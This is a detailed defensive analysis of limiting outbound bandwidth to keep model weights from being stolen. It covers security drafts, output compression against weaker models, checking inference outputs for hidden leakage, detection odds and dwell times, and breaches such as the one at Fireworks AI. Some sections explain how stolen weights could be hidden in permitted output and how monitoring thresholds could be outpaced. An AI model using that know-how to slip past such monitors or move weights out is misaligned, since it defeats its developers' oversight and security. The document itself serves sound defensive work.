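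It's also unclear how far the limits extend to Anthropic's cloud partners. Anthropic says partners must have equivalent security controls and gives examples, including access approval, audit logs and penetration tests. The examples don't include outbound limits, though the list may not be complete. If a partner's data centre had no cap, an attacker could copy the same weights out at the network's full speed.

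In version 0.1 of the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, control SC-7(10) requires hardware to cap the data leaving each weight enclave. Operators would set the cap according to the size of the model and the attackers they expect. They would also monitor traffic and test for leaks, but the cap is meant to work even if those measures fail and nobody notices the theft.

The control relies on models being much larger than the outputs they must send, but the draft doesn't specify how much larger and leaves the actual speeds open. The draft therefore proposes a cap but gives no evidence that a particular cap would work.

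The assumption is easier to satisfy in the draft's main use case, a developer whose models carry out AI research inside the company. The wider SL5 network has no outside connection and no public services, so data that gets past the enclave's cap is still on an isolated network. A company that serves millions of customers would have to send much more data across its boundary, directly to the internet.

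The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, with the goal of letting developers reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It acknowledges contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI and from former security leaders at Google, but notes that the contributors don't necessarily endorse it. Their involvement shows that some of the people who would have to implement the idea are paying attention to it, but it doesn't mean their companies have agreed to do so.

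Guo and Tomlinson note in their July 2026 NIST draft that some high-security AI data centres can limit the speed of the gateways through which data enters and leaves. They give no speeds and don't say whether hardware or software should enforce the limits. Public comment closed on 25 September 2026, so a later version may include more detail.

RAND's 2024 examples of limits on outbound data can be converted to average speeds. For the running example, the SL3 option of letting out less than 1% of the weights a year comes to about 5 kb/s. The 5% a year suggested for SL4 is about 25 kb/s, and the SL5 limit of 50 GB a month is about 154 kb/s. All three are far below the speed of a normal office connection, which helps explain why RAND's experts disagreed about whether such limits were practical.

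### Slower research and exceptions

A strict cap makes some research hard to do from outside the enclave. Researchers who study how a model works often record its activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates while processing text. A model with 100 layers might produce 10,000 of these numbers per layer for every token. At two bytes each, the activations for a million tokens would take up 2 TB, as much as the model's weights. Sending them out at 1 Mb/s would take 185 days.

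The researchers would have to analyse the activations inside the enclave and take out only the results. Thiergart and colleagues recommend this, but their other rules would slow the work. They prohibit interactive coding inside weight enclaves and require all code to be tested and digitally signed before it runs, so a researcher couldn't change one line and immediately try again.

Moving more tools into the enclave saves bandwidth, but it also gives more software access to the weights, and the draft recommends keeping as little software as possible in enclaves. An operator may therefore struggle to reduce both the traffic across the boundary and the amount of software behind it.

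One way to ease this conflict is to set different caps for models of different ability. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model only answer narrow questions from a weaker one, which would then write the full text for the user. In the SL5 draft, a protected model could send out a plan for an experiment for less capable models to carry out. Both arrangements reduce outbound data by having the stronger model do less of the work.

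Training across several sites is even harder to combine with a cap on outbound data. At 1 Mb/s, sending the 2 TB of gradients from a single training step would take 185 days. Developers who train this way want very fast links between sites. At 400 Gb/s, the whole model could move from one site to another in 40 seconds, so both sites would effectively be inside the same security boundary, and the weights would be only as safe as the less secure site.

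Staff will want exceptions when a cap gets in the way of urgent work, and even a short exception can let out more data than months of transfers under the cap. If an operator normally allows 1 Mb/s but opens a 10 Gb/s link for one hour, up to 4.5 TB can leave. That is more than two copies of the 16-bit model, and sending it under the normal cap would take 417 days.

RAND describes how attackers might also create the emergency themselves by disrupting an important service, in the hope that staff will bypass security to repair it, for instance by connecting debugging equipment to an isolated system. In 2025, Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses to its security controls among its next steps.

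An operator can make exceptions less dangerous by approving an amount of data instead of a period of time. Permission to send one 20 GB file exposes at most 20 GB, even if a thief replaces the file with part of the weights. The operator should subtract that amount from the site's total budget, since several small exceptions could otherwise add up to a full copy. Thiergart and colleagues are stricter and require anything above the enclave's limit to travel on encrypted drives, so staff never have a reason to open a faster link for an urgent request.

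## How much data a working AI service must send out

A limit on outbound data must be high enough for the service to send paying customers their answers. The protection it gives therefore depends on the size of that traffic relative to the weights, and on how much of the traffic a thief could use.

In his 2024 proposal for Redwood Research, Greenblatt argues that a service's output can be small enough for upload limits to hinder theft of the weights. He expects the economics of training to keep a model's lifetime output from greatly exceeding the size of its weights. Much of the data a model handles never has to leave the data center, and he thinks operators can compress the rest heavily.

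### Training budgets and lifetime output

Greenblatt expects a developer's most capable model to process at most 10 to 100 times as many tokens in service as were used to train it, and possibly fewer. A developer who expected to process far more than that would usually do better to spend more on training and serve a better model.

Under a rule of thumb called Chinchilla scaling, developers get the best model for a fixed training budget by using about 20 training tokens per parameter. The running example, with a trillion parameters, would need 20 trillion tokens. The rule assumes that a model uses every parameter for every token, which isn't true of mixture-of-experts models, but DeepSeek V4-Pro is still very close to that ratio, with 33 trillion training tokens for 1.6 trillion parameters.

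If the developer spends as much computing power on serving the model as on training it, the model would process 60 trillion tokens in its lifetime, because a token takes roughly three times as much computing in training as in service. If a tenth of those are output, the model writes 6 trillion tokens, which take up 12 TB at 16 bits each, six times the size of the 16-bit weights. At 1 bit each, they take up 0.75 TB, less than half the size of the weights.

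The argument is weaker for cheaper models. Developers often train a small model on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, because the extra training improves it without making it more expensive to run, and then use it for an enormous number of requests. Greenblatt gives GPT-3.5 Turbo as a probable example and accepts that upload limits might protect such models less well. Developers have more incentive to train small models this way when the models reason at length before answering, since each answer can take thousands of tokens and the developer wants each token to be cheap.

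### Prompts, reasoning and discarded drafts

Customers already have their prompts, so the service doesn't need to send them back. Greenblatt thinks it is plausible that most of the tokens a model processes are prompt tokens.

Much of what the model writes can stay inside the data centre too. Many models write a long chain of reasoning that users don't need to see. A service may also generate several answers and send only the best. If a model writes four drafts, each with 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 500-token answer, it generates 22,000 tokens, but only 500 of them, about 2%, have to leave. Greenblatt would store the rest inside and release it only if a monitoring AI flagged it for review.

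The developer's own researchers may be among the heaviest users. Greenblatt suggests giving them servers next to the inference data centre, with a separate upload limit around those servers. Much of their data would then never reach the outside world, although a thief could still try to move weights into the researchers' servers first.

### Coding answers against a weaker model

Greenblatt proposes dividing the service between two sites to shrink the remaining output. The inner site holds the strong model and has the strict upload limit. The outer site serves customers and holds only a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The inner site also has a copy of the weaker model.

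When a question arrives, the outer site numbers it and passes it to the inner site. There, the strong model writes an answer, and the weak model is used to compress it. The outer site decompresses the answer with its own copy of the weak model and sends it to the customer. The cap applies only to the compressed answers passing between the sites, because the outer site has no valuable weights to lose.

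The compression works because the weak model can guess most of the strong model's words. After "The capital of France is", both models expect "Paris", so the inner site hardly needs to send anything. It needs more bits when the strong model writes something the weak one didn't expect. A token to which the weak model gives probability p costs

bits = −log₂ p

A token with a probability of 99% takes 0.014 bits to encode, one with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1% takes 6.6 bits. A 20-token sentence in which 19 tokens have a probability of 99% and one has a probability of 1% takes about 7 bits, or 0.35 bits per token. Without compression, each token would take 15 to 18 bits, enough to pick one entry from a vocabulary of 30,000 to 200,000.

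Arithmetic coding can encode a token in less than one bit. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it into slices, one for each possible next token, with widths equal to the weak model's probabilities. It keeps the slice for the token the strong model chose, divides that slice in the same way for the next token, and so on. At the end, it sends one binary number inside the final slice. Predictable tokens barely narrow the interval, so a long run of them adds almost no digits.

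The developer can improve the compression by training the weak model to imitate the strong one. It can also train the strong model to write shorter answers that the weak model can predict more easily, though this may make the answers worse.

Two practical problems could reduce the savings. Both copies of the weak model must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* warns that small rounding differences between machines can make decoding fail completely. Short messages are also inefficient. Greenblatt imagines sending 10 tokens for each of 128 customers in one message, which at 0.1 bits per token is 128 bits of content. The addressing data on an ordinary internet packet takes at least 320 bits, so he assumes a new protocol that uses much less.

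### How well the coding works in tests

Greenblatt thought compression to 0.1 bits per token was plausible, but said he was "radically uncertain". The researcher Fabien Roger ran a small test for him with Pythia, a family of open research models. Roger trained a larger Pythia model to answer instructions, trained a smaller one to imitate its answers, and measured how well the smaller model predicted new answers from the larger one. These answers needed less than 1 bit per token. Compression improved as both models grew, but Greenblatt thought it was unlikely to get below 0.1 bits per token without further measures.

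This was an easy version of the problem because the larger model always chose its most probable token, whereas commercial services usually add some randomness. Greenblatt proposed that both sites share the random seed, the number that determines those random choices, but he wasn't sure which coding scheme would suit this approach.

*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* tested output coding on real conversations with chatbots. The open model Mistral-7B compressed the text to 18% of its original size, and versions trained on particular topics compressed it to 9%. Mistral-7B's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, or 15 bits per token, so these ratios correspond to 2.7 and 1.4 bits per token. The topic-trained versions ranged from about 0.8 bits per token for role-play to 1.7 for general chat and creative writing. Mistral-7B hadn't learned to imitate one particular strong model, so a system built to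 do that might compress the text further.

The paper also describes changing the answers themselves to reduce their compressed size. Claude Opus solved competition mathematics problems at length, then rewrote its solutions as briefly as possible. The rewritten solutions were about a quarter as long but harder to predict, so the compressed size only halved, to around 0.5 bits for each token of the original. Choosing the most compressible of several solutions changed accuracy by at most a few percentage points. Whether the compressible solutions were as clear or as useful for learning was not measured.

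In the most extreme design, a small model writes the answer and can ask the large model ten yes-or-no questions, so the large model has to send out only ten bits. On problems that Claude Haiku got wrong and Claude Opus got right, this corrected 23–72% of Haiku's answers on easier benchmarks and 7–38% on harder ones. Much of the improvement came from Haiku checking its own work. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Haiku corrected 19% of its mistakes when it answered its own questions and 23% when Opus answered them. Opus was also given the correct answers during the main tests, which it wouldn't have in a real service.

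| Method | Approximate bits per token of the original answer |
| --- | --- |
| No compression | 15–18 |
| Mistral-7B | 2.7 |
| Mistral-7B trained on the topic | 1.4 |
| Small Pythia model imitating a larger one | Under 1 |
| Short rewrite, then coding | 0.5 |
| Greenblatt's optimistic figure | 0.1 |
| Ten yes-or-no answers | 0.01–0.06 |

On this evidence, a developer could reasonably plan for about 1 bit per token. Neither test came close to the further tenfold reduction needed to send the strong model's full answer at 0.1 bits per token.

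### The GPT-6 estimate

Greenblatt applied the idea to GPT-6, which was hypothetical in 2024. He assumed that GPT-4's compressed weights take up 1 TB and that each generation has ten times as many parameters as the last, so GPT-6 would take up 100 TB, or 10^14 bytes. He then imagined it writing a short book of 100,000 tokens for each of the 8 billion people on Earth. At 0.1 bits per token, those 8 × 10^14 tokens would take up about 10^13 bytes, a tenth of the size of the weights.

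He compared this with OpenAI's output, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, put at about 100 billion words a day. If GPT-4 wrote a tenth of them, it would produce about 2 trillion tokens in six months. If output grew tenfold with each generation, GPT-6 would produce 2 × 10^14 tokens in the same time, a quarter of the number in the books.

The conclusion depends heavily on how compactly the books are encoded. They would take up 10^14 bytes, the same as the weights, at the 1 bit per token that tests support, and 16 times as much without compression.

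The assumed size of the model matters just as much. Kimi K3's files total 1.56 TB, 1/64 of the size Greenblatt assumes for GPT-6. If the 2 TB model in the running example wrote the same books, its output would be five times the size of its 16-bit weights and 20 times the size of a 4-bit copy, even at 0.1 bits per token. Closed models may be much larger than open ones, but their developers don't publish the sizes.

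### Published token volumes

OpenAI (2025) reported 6 billion tokens a minute on its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Google's *Q4 earnings call* gave more than 10 billion a minute for direct API use of Google's own models. Google's chief executive, Pichai (2026), said in *Q2 2026 earnings call* that this had reached 22 billion by July 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, counted 3.2 quadrillion tokens a month across all its products, up from 9.7 trillion two years earlier.

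| Figure | Tokens a day | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's 100 billion words | 0.13 trillion | Output of all OpenAI's models |
| OpenAI's API, 2025 | 8.6 trillion | All models, input and output not separated |
| Google's APIs, July 2026 | 32 trillion | All models, input and output not separated |
| All Google products, 2026 | 107 trillion | All models, input and output not separated |

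Totals of processed tokens greatly overstate how much data an AI service must send out, because they include prompts and hidden reasoning, which can stay inside the service. The Decoder's *Google boasts 1.3 quadrillion tokens each month* says that an earlier company-wide total mostly reflected computing effort, not real use.

An upload limit also has to accommodate the output of a single model, and none of these figures shows how much that is. Google says that Gemini 3 Pro processed three times as many tokens a day as Gemini 2.5 Pro, but gives neither number. Pichai describes the cheaper Flash models as the "workhorse" series, so Google's largest models may account for only a modest part of the total.

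If a tenth of the tokens on Google's APIs were output, and one leading model produced a third of that output, that model would generate about a trillion tokens a day. Both fractions are guesses, and the true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, but a trillion is a useful round number for a popular model.

It's also hard to reconcile with the training-budget argument. Google's APIs process about as many tokens in a day as DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro. If the model in the running example took in nine trillion tokens a day and generated one trillion, it would reach its expected lifetime total of 60 trillion in six days. A developer with that much demand might train a larger model, as Greenblatt expects, but might also prefer a small one that is cheap to run.

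### A trillion output tokens a day

The next table gives figures for the running example, assuming an output of a trillion tokens a day. The last column shows the share of that output a thief would need in order to collect a 4-bit copy within a year.

| Bits per token | Output a day | Time for output to equal 2 TB | Time for output to equal 0.5 TB | Share needed to take 0.5 TB in a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
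| 16 | 2 TB | 1 day | 6 hours | 0.07% |
| 1.4 | 175 GB | 11 days | 3 days | 0.8% |
| 1 | 125 GB | 16 days | 4 days | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 160 days | 40 days | 11% |

Even at 0.1 bits per token, a year's output totals 4.6 TB, more than twice the size of the 16-bit weights and nine times the size of a 4-bit copy. The strictest kind of upload limit keeps the total data sent over the service's lifetime below the size of the weights. If the developer set that limit to protect the 4-bit copy, the service would have to shut down after 40 days.

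A total limit could work for a less busy model or a larger one. At 0.1 bits per token, a service could write almost 110 billion tokens a day for a year and send out less than 0.5 TB. With ten times as many parameters, a 4-bit copy of the model would take up 5 TB, slightly more than the year's 4.6 TB of output.

Greenblatt estimated about a 25% chance of a cheap near-guarantee and a 60% chance of a useful defence after 30 to 50 hours of thinking and discussion, and no security expert had reviewed the post. The calculations here suggest a similar gap between the two goals. A near-guarantee for a popular model requires much better coding than the tests achieved, or a model much larger than the open ones. A useful delay requires only that a thief can't use more than about 1% of the output.

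### Images, speech, video and agents

Text is compact compared with images, speech and video. Brown and colleagues estimated how much data an AI service would send to an average user each day, starting with ten pages of text and adding one image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video. They assumed 100 million daily users, which gives the totals in the table.

| Service | Data per user a day | Total a day | Time for output to equal 2 TB |
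| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text | 30 KB | 3 TB | 16 hours |
| Text and images | 1.5 MB | 153 TB | 19 minutes |
| Text, images and speech | 30 MB | 3,030 TB | 57 seconds |
| Text, images, speech and video | 1.2 GB | 115,500 TB | 1.5 seconds |

The text estimate may be high. It is based on ten pages, or 5,000 words, per user per day, while Altman's figure of 100 billion words a day is only 1,000 words each for 100 million users. But OpenAI reported more than 800 million weekly ChatGPT users in 2025, so the largest services may have several times as many daily users as Brown and colleagues assumed.

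Their video service was hypothetical, but people have already made more than 50 billion images with Google's Nano Banana, by Alphabet's count. At 1.5 MB each, those images would take up 75,000 TB, equal to 37,500 copies of the running example. A cap on total outgoing data high enough to allow that would be too high to prevent exfiltration of the weights.

Operators can avoid most of this problem by keeping media generation off the weight servers, as Brown and colleagues suggest. An uncompressed 200-token description of an image takes up only 400 bytes. This approach doesn't help when the valuable model creates the images or sound itself, or when the image model is the one that needs protection.

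Agents, which carry out a task in many steps, can use many tokens without sending much out. Suppose an agent takes 50 steps, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to a record of its work, 400 of them written by the model. The model rereads the whole record at every step, so it processes about 2.5 million input tokens but writes only 20,000, less than 1% of the total.

How much of that output leaves depends on where the agent works. If it runs programs on a machine inside the boundary, only the finished result has to leave, but an agent that controls a customer's computer has to send out every command. Greenblatt notes that keeping intermediate work inside adds complexity, because the service has to store it and retrieve it for later steps.

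Agents also remove the limit that human reading speed puts on demand for text. A person who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through about 160,000 tokens. An agent that writes 100 tokens a second all day produces 8.6 million, over 50 times as many. If companies run large numbers of agents outside the boundary, text output could grow much faster than the number of users.

### The share a thief could use

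An intruder who controls the servers can misuse permitted output to carry other data. How much gets out depends on two fractions:

f = a × u

where a is the share of the service's output that reaches the thief, and u is the share of that output that can carry stolen data.

Both fractions should be well below 1. Greenblatt argues that faking or altering a large part of the traffic for a long time would be hard to hide, even for someone who had taken over every server.

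Brown and colleagues assume that a thief could control at most 0.2% of the accounts without attracting attention, and could use at most 10% of the data sent to those accounts. That makes f equal to 0.02%. For their text-only service, the thief would get 600 MB a day and need nine years to collect 2 TB. Adding images cuts this to 65 days, adding speech to about three days, and adding video to two hours. Brown and colleagues took the 10% from research on text and applied it to the other media for simplicity, so the figures for those media are rougher. The 0.2% depends on the thief being unable to read answers sent to other customers, which might not be true of a state that can intercept internet traffic.

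When a service's outgoing data is tightly capped, compressing its answers makes theft more disruptive, because the model weights stay about the same size. At 16 bits per token, 1 GB of stolen data displaces 500 million tokens of real answers. At 0.1 bits per token, it displaces 80 billion, or 8% of a day's output for a service that writes a trillion tokens daily. Customers would be much more likely to notice the larger loss.

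### Checking answers against the model

Operators can reduce u by checking whether the model produced the outgoing answers. Language models choose among likely tokens at random, but a seed determines a computer's random choices. A trusted server with the same model, prompt and seed should therefore make nearly the same choices. The remaining differences come mostly from rounding, because processors add numbers in different orders.

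In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, this trusted server rechecks a random sample of answers and flags tokens that rounding is unlikely to explain. Checking an answer takes less computing time than writing one, since the model can process a finished answer all at once instead of producing it token by token. The operator also needs to check only a small share of the traffic. If a service sends 500 million messages a day and 1% of them carry stolen data, a random sample of 0.02% of all messages would include about a thousand that carry stolen data.

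The paper tested the method on four open models, using 500 ordinary chat prompts and answers of up to 500 tokens. For the largest model, Qwen3-30B, the method cut the usable share to below 0.5%, which would make a theft take more than 200 times as long. That share is an upper limit on what could pass the check, so a real thief would probably manage less. The result may not hold for a model with a trillion parameters, and the paper does not establish how much higher the share might be if an attacker chose the prompts.

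A defender can't multiply this gain by the gain from compression. The paper's formulas suggest that the 0.5% is a share of the roughly 17 bits that one uncompressed token can carry, or about 0.09 bits per token. For a trillion tokens a day, that is about 10 GB, whether the answers take up 2 TB uncompressed or 125 GB compressed. A thief who received every answer could collect 0.5 TB in about 50 days, but one who received only 0.2% of them would need more than 60 years.

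The paper's example seems to contain a unit error. It describes a 1 TB model and "1000Gb of traffic per day", and says that checking extends the theft from about one day to more than 200. But 1,000 gigabits is 125 GB, so the theft would take eight days without checking and 1,600 with it. The one-day figure is correct for 1,000 gigabytes, and another calculation in the paper assumes 1 TB of text a day, so "Gb" almost certainly means gigabytes.

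The paper also gives two figures for the false-positive rate, which is how often the check flags honest output. The abstract puts it below 10^-2, or 1%, while the list of contributions puts it at 10^-2%, or 0.01%. If the rate applies to each token, an honest answer of 500 tokens would trigger five false flags on average at 1%. At 0.01%, only about one answer in 20 would trigger any.

The method also relies on a trusted server and on records that the intruder can't alter, and the tests covered only text. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) report in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* that even an improved check failed to detect some leaks of a few hundredths of a bit per token within 250 responses. They think that rate could be slow enough to hinder bulk theft of weights, but not the theft of small secrets.

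## What delay buys, and what a size limit leaves exposed

At a leak rate of a few hundredths of a bit per token, a thief would need a very long time to copy the weights. The fifth premise of a size-based defence is that someone will notice the leak, or the model will lose its value, before the copy is complete.

### Three speeds of theft

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* sorts thefts by speed. A fast theft finishes before any person can react. An intermediate one takes days or weeks, which gives security staff a chance to find it and step in. A slow one takes months or years, and by the end the model may no longer be worth having.

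In the paper's example of a fast theft, an intruder controls 10,000 servers and makes each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights. For a 4-bit copy of the running example, each server would have to send only 50 MB, which takes less than seven minutes at 1 Mb/s.

At that speed, only an automatic cut-off helps. The amount that leaves before the link closes is

L = A + R × f × t

where A is the amount that has to leave before an alarm goes off and t is the time from the alarm to the cut-off. Suppose the alarm goes off after 5 GB of unexplained traffic, and the thief has the whole of a 10 Gb/s link. If the equipment closes the link within a minute, the thief gets 80 GB, about a sixth of the 4-bit copy. If an engineer has to read the alarm first and takes half an hour, the thief gets 2.3 TB, more than the whole 16-bit model. On a 100 Mb/s link, the same slow engineer would limit the loss to 27.5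 GB. But every false alarm takes a paying service offline, so operators have a reason to set A high or to put a person in charge of the switch.

Ordinary data thieves already work quickly. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* covers more than 750 incidents. In the fastest cases, attackers took data out 72 minutes after first getting in, a quarter of the time they needed a year earlier. Sophos' *Nowhere, man* (2026) covers 661 cases, most of them at companies with fewer than 1,000 employees. In those cases, data left about 79 hours after the attack began and 1.87 hours before anyone detected it. Nearly four-fifths of these thefts took place outside business hours.

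A lead of 1.87 hours is plenty for stealing contracts or customer records. Whether it is enough for stealing weights depends on the speed of the link. In that time, an attacker can move 8.4 TB at 10 Gb/s, but only 84 GB at 100 Mb/s and less than 1 GB at 1 Mb/s. A defender no faster than the companies in Sophos' cases could therefore still stop the theft of the weights if the link were slow.

### The chance of finishing unnoticed

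In a theft that lasts weeks or longer, the thief has to stay hidden the whole time. If the chance of detection is p on each day, and the days are independent, the chance of finishing unnoticed is

(1 − p)^T

where T is the transfer time in days.

Brown and colleagues apply this formula to a model with 1.8 trillion parameters at 16 bits each, or 3.6 TB, as a rough stand-in for GPT-4. In their text-only case, the thief collects 600 MB a day and would need 6,000 days, or more than 16 years, to get the full model. They also consider 32-fold compression, which cuts the time to 188 days. The table adds two milder levels of compression.

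| Bits per parameter | Days needed | Chance of finishing if p is 0.1% | Chance of finishing if p is 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 6,000 | 0.2% | Practically zero |
| 4 | 1,500 | 22% | Practically zero |
| 1.15 | 431 | 65% | 1.3% |
| 0.5 (32-fold compression) | 188 | 83% | 15% |

The last row assumes more compression than the evidence supports. But existing techniques are enough for the 4-bit row, where the thief's chance rises from one in 400 to more than one in five.

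These results depend heavily on p, which Brown and colleagues assumed rather than measured. They chose 0.1% because they expect attackers to adjust their activity to keep the risk low, and they call the value "highly situational". Raising it to 1% cuts the thief's chance in the last row from 83% to 15%. An outsider can't measure p for a particular company, and the company could only estimate it, for example by hiring testers to attempt a theft and seeing how long they go undetected.

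There are two reasons to expect p to be higher on an inference server than on an office network. The server does one job, so unusual behaviour should stand out, and the thief has to run the compression on the victim's machines, where someone might notice the extra computing. But Brown and colleagues point out that the load on these servers varies a lot from hour to hour, which could hide a thief's activity.

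They also concede that their model ignores how detection might rise with activity. This matters a great deal for caps. Suppose p is proportional to the speed of the theft. A thief who goes ten times faster then faces ten times the daily risk for a tenth of the time. At a p of 1% over 18.8 days, the chance of finishing is still 83%. Writing r for the amount stolen per day and k for the detection risk per unit of data, the formula becomes

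(1 − k × r)^(S / r) ≈ e^(−k × S)

and the speed drops out. Under this assumption, slowing the thief down gains the defender nothing, though a larger model is still safer than a smaller one. A cap is most valuable against the kind of detection that doesn't depend on traffic, such as a routine inspection that turns up the intruder's software. The longer the theft takes, the more inspections the thief has to survive.

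### How long intruders stay hidden

Dwell time is the period between an intruder's arrival and their discovery. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) from Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, gives a median of 14 days for the cases the firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for North Korean IT workers, who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that gives intruders hidden access, averaged 393 days.

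If p is constant, a median of m days implies that

p = 1 − 0.5^(1/m)

and an average of 393 days implies a p of 1/393. The table compares these values with the assumption by Brown and colleagues. The last column shows how much data a thief could send in the stated time with 1 Mb/s to themselves.

| Cases | Time unnoticed | Implied p | Chance of lasting 188 days | Data sent at 1 Mb/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
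| Sophos, all cases | 3 days (median) | 21% | Practically zero | 32 GB |
| Mandiant, all cases | 14 days (median) | 4.8% | 0.01% | 151 GB |
| Mandiant, espionage | 122 days (median) | 0.57% | 34% | 1.3 TB |
| Mandiant, BRICKSTORM | 393 days (average) | 0.25% | 62% | 4.2 TB |
| Brown and colleagues' assumption | 693 days (median) | 0.1% | 83% | 7.5 TB |

The assumed 0.1% therefore looks somewhat generous to the thief. With the values for espionage and BRICKSTORM, a thief who needs 188 days would succeed in between a third and two-thirds of attempts. A thief who needs 1,500 days for a 4-bit copy would succeed in 0.02% to 2% of attempts. A cap of 1 Mb/s looks too high against spies, who could typically take the 4-bit copy twice before anyone found them. To stop a thief from finishing that copy within 393 days, the operator would have to limit the transfer to about 120 kb/s.

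Dwell times probably understate how long a careful weight thief could go undetected, because they include only intruders who were found. In 14% of Mandiant's cases, the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom, which a weight thief has no reason to do. In another 34%, an outsider told the victim. Companies found the first evidence themselves in only 52% of cases.

A single value of p also hides large differences between intruders. Suppose half of them are clumsy, with a 20% chance of discovery each day, and half are skilled, with a 0.1% chance. About 41% of all intruders would then last 188 days, all of them skilled, whereas almost none would if every intruder faced the average daily chance of about 10%. An operator who takes the overall median of 14 days as a guide would badly underestimate how long the attackers most likely to want model weights can stay undetected.

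An AI developer can count every byte that leaves a weight server, and few of the companies in these statistics had a comparable warning sign. But the count has to be reliable. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) describes spies who establish themselves on routers and other network devices that can't run normal security software. An operator might use the same kind of device to enforce a cap or count traffic, so BRICKSTORM is a good reason to use separate, simple hardware for those jobs.

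The running total also has to go back far enough. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so if a theft took 188 days, an investigator who checked the logs on the last day would see only the last 90 days of it. The developer should keep the running total for as long as the model is worth stealing, even if it deletes the detailed records.

### Whether an old copy is worthless

Even if nobody notices the theft, a copy that takes two years to complete may have no commercial value by the time it is finished, as *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* and RAND both suggest.

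Recent models support this view. A thief who began stealing a leading closed model in December 2025 and needed 188 days would have finished in June 2026. That year, anyone could download V4-Flash, which performs roughly as well on reasoning tasks, so few customers would pay for access to the stolen model.

Dangerous abilities don't fade in the same way. A model that can help someone make a weapon in 2026 can give the same help in 2030, whatever newer models can do. An old copy with its safety training removed may even be more useful for crime than the latest model with its safeguards in place.

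A simple formula separates these two kinds of value:

V = F + (1 − F) × 2^(−T/h)

where V is the share of the original value left after T days, F is the share that doesn't age, and h is the time in which the rest loses half its value. For illustration, take h as 180 days. If F is zero, the copy keeps 48% of its value after 188 days and 0.3% after 1,500. If F is 30%, it still has 30% of its value after 1,500 days, and no realistic delay will reduce that much further.

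F depends on the ability in question. In April 2026, Anthropic limited its Mythos model to about 40 large technology firms so that they could fix security holes before attackers found them, according to *Anthropic probes unauthorized access to its advanced Mythos AI model* (AFP, in Daily Sabah, 2026). For those holes, even a few months' delay helps a lot, because a thief who finishes copying the weights after the repairs can't exploit them. But plenty of software never gets repaired, and the thief could use the model to look for new holes. Help with biological weapons is a harder case, since a software update can't fix society's vulnerability to them.

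Public models may eventually acquire the same dangerous abilities as a stolen model, which would make the theft less important without making anyone safer. A developer can reasonably count on a model's ageing to discourage a competitor from stealing it, but against someone who wants a dangerous ability, it should count on delay only to give others time to prepare.

### Leaks and thefts so far

Bandwidth limits played no part in the best-known leaks, because the developers had already given the weights to people outside their own networks. In early 2023, Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA models with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly. The largest LLaMA had 65 billion parameters, or 130 GB at 16 bits, which a 100 Mb/s line can carry in under three hours. In January 2024, a quantized Mistral model appeared online, and the company's chief executive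 blamed an employee of a customer with early access.

In October 2026, intruders twice breached Fireworks AI, which runs open models for more than 10,000 companies. The company first said it had found no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. In November, it added datasets and incomplete model weights to its list of what had been accessed, according to *警惕AI資安風險*, a Taiwanese news report (林, 2026).

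It's unclear what "incomplete" means here. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report of "partially created" models and connects them with the earlier breach. "Partially created" could mean unfinished training runs, while 林's wording could also mean parts of finished files. The Russian outlet Инк only lists model weights among the compromised data. These accounts don't give the amount of data or establish that a usable model was taken.

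The case is weak evidence about size. Fireworks works with open models, so some of its customers' models are probably adapted versions of weights that anyone can download. A thief would then need only the changes, which can be far smaller than the model. The case does show that intruders now reach weights at a company that serves models, as well as at those that train them.

It also shows how long it can take to establish what an intruder got. Инк reports that Fireworks noticed suspicious activity on 24 October, the day the second intrusion began. UA.News' *Notion Confirms Leak of User Correspondence Due to Fireworks AI Hack* (2026) describes what followed for one customer, the software company Notion:

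- On 2 November, Fireworks told its partners about the intrusion, and the developers first believed it had affected only synthetic test data.
- On 6 November, Fireworks warned that real customer records might have leaked.
- On 8 November, the list of stolen data was final, 15 days after the intrusion.

With an independent meter, a developer could rule out the theft of a large model over the network much sooner. If the meter showed that only 3 GB had left the site since the intruder arrived, a full copy could not have gone out that way. The developer would still have to check for stolen drives and for secrets small enough to fit in 3 GB.

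Sometimes a developer will first learn of a theft when a copy of the weights turns up. To trace leaked copies, Brown and colleagues tested a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern of tiny changes to the weights. The pattern encodes 128 bits that identify when and where the developer made that copy, plus extra bits to correct errors. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and it was still readable after further training on 1.2 million tokens. If every site has its own watermark, the developer can use the one in a leaked copy to tell which site to investigate.

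Brown and colleagues prefer watermarking to the other two defences they tested, which try to make the weights harder to compress or to piece together. But a watermark doesn't slow a theft, and they did not test deliberate attempts to remove it. Repairing a heavily compressed copy can take a billion tokens of training, hundreds of times as many as in their test, and the compression itself might damage the watermark.

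### Keys, code and customer data

The Fireworks intruders did more visible damage with small amounts of data than with weights. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that they took secrets, the keys and passwords that give people and programs access to a system. One of these seems to have led to an attack on Cursor, which makes a programming tool and said the attack began with an access key it had given Fireworks. According to Инк, the attacker then used exposed login details to publish a malicious extension.

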